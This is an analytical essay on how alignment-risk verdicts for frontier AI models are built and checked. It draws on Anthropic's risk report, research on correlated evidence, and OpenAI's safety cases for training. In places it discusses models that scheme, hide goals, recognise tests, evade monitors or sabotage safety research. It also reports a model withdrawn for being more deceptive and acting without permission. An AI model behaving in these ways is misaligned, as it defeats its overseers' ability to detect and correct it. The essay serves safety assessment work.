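A reviewer with this much access can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. But unless it repeats the experiments, it has to trust the developer's account of them and can't easily tell whether something important is missing. The developer may not know either. One of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, before METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

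### Eight claims in one verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how one verdict can depend on many different judgments. Its section on misalignment has eight main claims. The right-hand column gives the kind of evidence that could settle each one.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Experiments, plus judgment about how well they brought out the models' abilities |
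| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Experiments, plus judgment about the consequences |
| Unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Mostly judgment, informed by experiments |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Mostly judgment |
| Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Procedures to confirm that safeguards are in place, and experiments to see how well they work |
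| Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | The same, plus judgment about a model nobody has seen |
| The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Judgment |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Procedures to check who can alter a model, plus judgment |

Each of these claims takes some expertise to verify. The easiest parts to check concern the safeguards, which include monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes. An engineer can confirm that a monitor is running, and an experimenter can stage bad behaviour and count how often the monitor catches it. It is harder to verify that the analysis of threats is sufficient, because that means nobody has missed an important route to catastrophe, and no experiment can cover every possible route.

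Anthropic supports the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four arguments. It says that its experience with earlier models suggests such misalignment is unlikely, and that its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes suggests it is "somewhat unlikely". It also thinks the specific training it used is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment, and that, given its alignment assessment, misalignment is unlikely to be present.

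Several moderately reassuring arguments can justify a very reassuring conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably comes largely from tests similar to those it ran on the new ones. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, both the old and new models would look safer than they are, and two of the four arguments would weaken together.

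The same problem arises when combining the chance of misalignment with the chance that safeguards fail. To use invented numbers, suppose a model has a 2% chance of being pervasively misaligned, and the safeguards fail 40% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 0.8% risk. But a misaligned model that passed the audits is probably good at hiding, and might also be good at evading monitors. If the safeguards fail 80% of the time against that kind of model, the risk is 1.6%. Someone who tests the safeguards only against models that are bad at evading them will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

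### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new model's rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

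By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic had changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low". It said recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. Three weeks later, in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic said its overall assessment "remains" low, as set out in the August risk report.

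Anthropic raised the rating because it had learned more about things its models had already done, not because a new model had done worse on a test. This was a good reason to be less confident, but it also means that Anthropic had been giving "very low" ratings without knowing about some of the most relevant evidence.

The rating is Anthropic's own judgment. The Opus 5.5 card cites external testing to support a different conclusion, that the model is still far from being able to substitute for the company's research staff. Anyone can compare the system cards and see that the rating changed, but an assessor would have to weigh the whole case again to decide whether "low" is right.

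### Relating a proxy to the property

Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens when AI agents do more and more of the research behind such verdicts. In the plan they examine, people first confirm that an initial agent isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Each agent then helps assess a slightly stronger one, much like Leike's levels of assistance.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that the verdict could be badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone and the evidence looks convincing. They set aside two other possible failures. The first agent might be scheming after all and sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to make the next agent safe, though in that case people would at least know they had failed.

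They identify two tasks that are especially likely to cause this. One is judging what a proxy shows about the property that matters. Developers can improve a model's programming by training it, scoring it and trying again, but nobody can safely deploy a potentially dangerous system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers must instead study honesty tests, deliberately flawed models or internal probes, then judge what the results mean for the real system. Overestimating an experiment's relevance can make every assessment that cites it too optimistic.

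People still make most of these judgments, sometimes informally. Bowkis and colleagues cite a survey of Anthropic's staff in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card as an example of how such judgments might enter an assessment. They also mention a related difficult task, choosing which research to pursue. The researchers in TASTE mostly disagreed on that task.

Researchers in other sciences make mistakes like this too, but they often recover because later experiments expose the errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later correction, because an overly optimistic verdict could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Their argument is strongest for a system that could do irreversible damage. After the incidents in July, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI could still investigate and change their safeguards.

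### Ten clean studies that share an assumption

The other difficult task is combining pieces of evidence that could be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might depend on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

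Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each study is certain to come out clean if the system is safe, and has a 50% chance of coming out clean if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the chance that an unsafe system gets ten clean results is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

An assessor who starts out thinking that the system has a 50% chance of being unsafe should therefore end up thinking that the risk is about 0.1%:

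(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.001

Now suppose all ten studies share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, whether or not the system is safe. If it is false, every study comes out clean regardless. The chance that an unsafe system gets ten clean results is now

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.201

and the remaining risk is 0.201 / 1.201, or about 17%. The results are the same as before, but the risk is roughly 170 times as high.

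Running more studies of the same kind hardly helps.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Risk after 10 clean studies | Risk after 100 clean studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 17% |

Testing the assumption, or using studies that don't depend on it, helps much more. If five of the ten studies depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being false, the risk after ten clean results falls to about 5%. The assessor therefore needs to know what the studies have in common, which a count of clean results doesn't show.

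Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of shared error. AI agents may share weights, training data or a reward model. The people reviewing their work may share biases, and the studies may share methods and concepts. Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others may be unknown to everyone involved.

Checking the studies in pairs isn't always enough to show that their errors are independent. Suppose three studies are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as you would expect if their errors were unrelated. If the number of wrong studies is always odd, all three are wrong a quarter of the time instead of an eighth, and comparing two at a time would not reveal this.

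The connections can also change suddenly. Suppose many studies depend on the assumption that a model can't manipulate its own training, and then a new model learns to. All of those studies could become unreliable at once, even if they were right about every earlier model.

Using fewer studies makes it easier to understand how they connect. An AI agent could pick the most important studies from a large collection, but the assessor would then have to trust the agent's choice.

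### Why AI-made errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect mistakes in AI-generated research to be harder to catch than mistakes in human research. One, covered earlier, is that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its origin in ways that a human reviewer would never check.

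AI-generated studies may share more errors than human ones, because a few models could produce most of them. There may also be far more studies, which makes connections harder to find and puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly. Finally, some arguments for the safety of very advanced systems may use concepts that people can't follow, which would prevent reviewers from finding errors in them.

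These problems could get worse if agents design the measurements as well as the methods. People designed the performance gap recovered, the score that Wen and colleagues' agents tried to improve. If an agent designed a flawed measure and other agents spent months optimising for it, the flaw would affect all their results.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for all this but don't measure it, and they accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. People trained in the same few universities can share mistakes too. AI agents could repeat each other's experiments more often than people usually do, but repetition wouldn't expose an assumption they all share. Using several companies' models might help, unless the models learned the assumption from the same published research.

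### Remedies

One approach is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, developers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since the correct answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training can be no better than the existing tests. To check whether the skill has carried over, someone would have to grade the agent's new experiments, which people can't do reliably. A good theory of how models generalise could avoid this problem, but nobody has one yet.

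Another approach is to break the verdict into smaller questions, as debate does. Some of those questions are still hard, and Bowkis and colleagues raise a further objection about combining the answers. Debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, so it is clear how the answers fit together. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the assessor also needs to know how the uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods don't handle this satisfactorily.

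Engineers who write safety cases in other fields have proposed combining related judgments with Bayesian belief networks. These diagrams show which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions and attach probabilities to the connections. Once someone has drawn the network, a computer can do the arithmetic. The diagram makes the assessor's assumptions easier to challenge, but it will omit any connection that nobody thought of.

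Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent distil a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The more accurate its predictions, the more of the original research the new studies would have captured. People could then read a handful of studies carefully instead of skimming thousands. But if the original studies share a mistake, the new ones could reproduce it and still get a high score.

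To check whether such methods work, researchers need cases where they know the answer. They could plant errors in a collection of papers and see which review methods find them, much like Leike's test with planted flaws. They could also ask agents to forecast related events, which would test whether the agents combine uncertainties correctly.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Developers also have to make such decisions before a model is finished, because training itself can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour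 of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation should cover how the developer trains the model to be aligned, contains it and monitors it. OpenAI wants to search training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, attack its own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically.

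Many safeguards are easy to check. An engineer can trigger a false alert, leave it unanswered and see whether training stops. It is much harder to tell whether the monitors would recognise every serious problem or whether the safeguards together are enough.

OpenAI's answer for the harder part is to have people challenge the case. Someone outside the team that wrote it should write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The vetoes won't help if all the leaders overlook the same flaw. The dissenter is useful mainly if they question an assumption that everyone else shares.

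The guidelines also say that OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a security hole that might invalidate a safety case. They say that auditors should have enough access to verify the case, and that OpenAI should publish its findings after a serious incident.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list and thinks following them would be a huge improvement. But he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list that covers only the risks people have thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would give assessors evidence about the model that they wouldn't get from a record of actual harm.

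Evidence is easier to combine when the verdict is negative. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Those findings were enough to reject the model, so the company didn't need to work out how the other results fitted together. To approve it, someone would have had to conclude that nothing important was wrong.

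By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

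OpenAI has also asked four outside organisations to examine parts of the evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't elicit subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
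- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These claims depend on each other. If a model could plan subversion without revealing it in its reasoning, finding no attempts in OpenAI's records would be much less reassuring. Apollo may publish the questions it couldn't answer, and OpenAI can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, so readers will have to take some of the evidence on trust. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

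### When people could leave the verdict to AI

If the evidence is too extensive or too difficult for people to weigh, they may want an AI system to do it. Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, considers when that would be safe in a 2025 essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* The essay helped inspire the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine. Clymer thinks safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI agents they can trust, and let those agents work out how to make much stronger systems safe. In the simplest version, the agents would be about as capable as the best human experts.

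Developers would need evidence that the agents are good enough at safety research and would do it conscientiously when nobody could check the result. The agents wouldn't have to be infallible, because the alternative is to rely on people, who also make mistakes. This standard is easier to meet than proving that every verdict is right.

The agent's competence is easier to check than its honesty, as with the AI advisors in *Safety Cases*, and researchers could test it on completed projects whose outcomes the agent hasn't seen. But by Bowkis and colleagues' argument, even an honest agent trained on human judgments could repeat the mistakes that human experts share. It might then do as well as people on every available test and still give the wrong verdict on a new system. Letting the agent decide could still be better than leaving the decision to people, especially if they were too rushed to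 read the evidence, but it wouldn't fix a mistaken assumption that everyone shared.

AI systems already have a small part in this process. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Such a review could catch a contradiction or a missing argument, which people could then confirm. Claude's approval is worth much less, because Claude is related to the models under review and may share their blind spots. A model with a hidden goal would also have a reason to approve.

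Checking an overall verdict on a system is almost as hard as reaching one, even though a single piece of evidence is often easier to check than to produce. A clerk can confirm that the cited results exist, and a specialist can check whether each study supports its own conclusion. To judge the verdict, an assessor also has to understand what the studies have in common and how each relates to the real system. That takes people with expertise in several fields and access to the developer's unpublished evidence, and even they could miss an assumption they all share.
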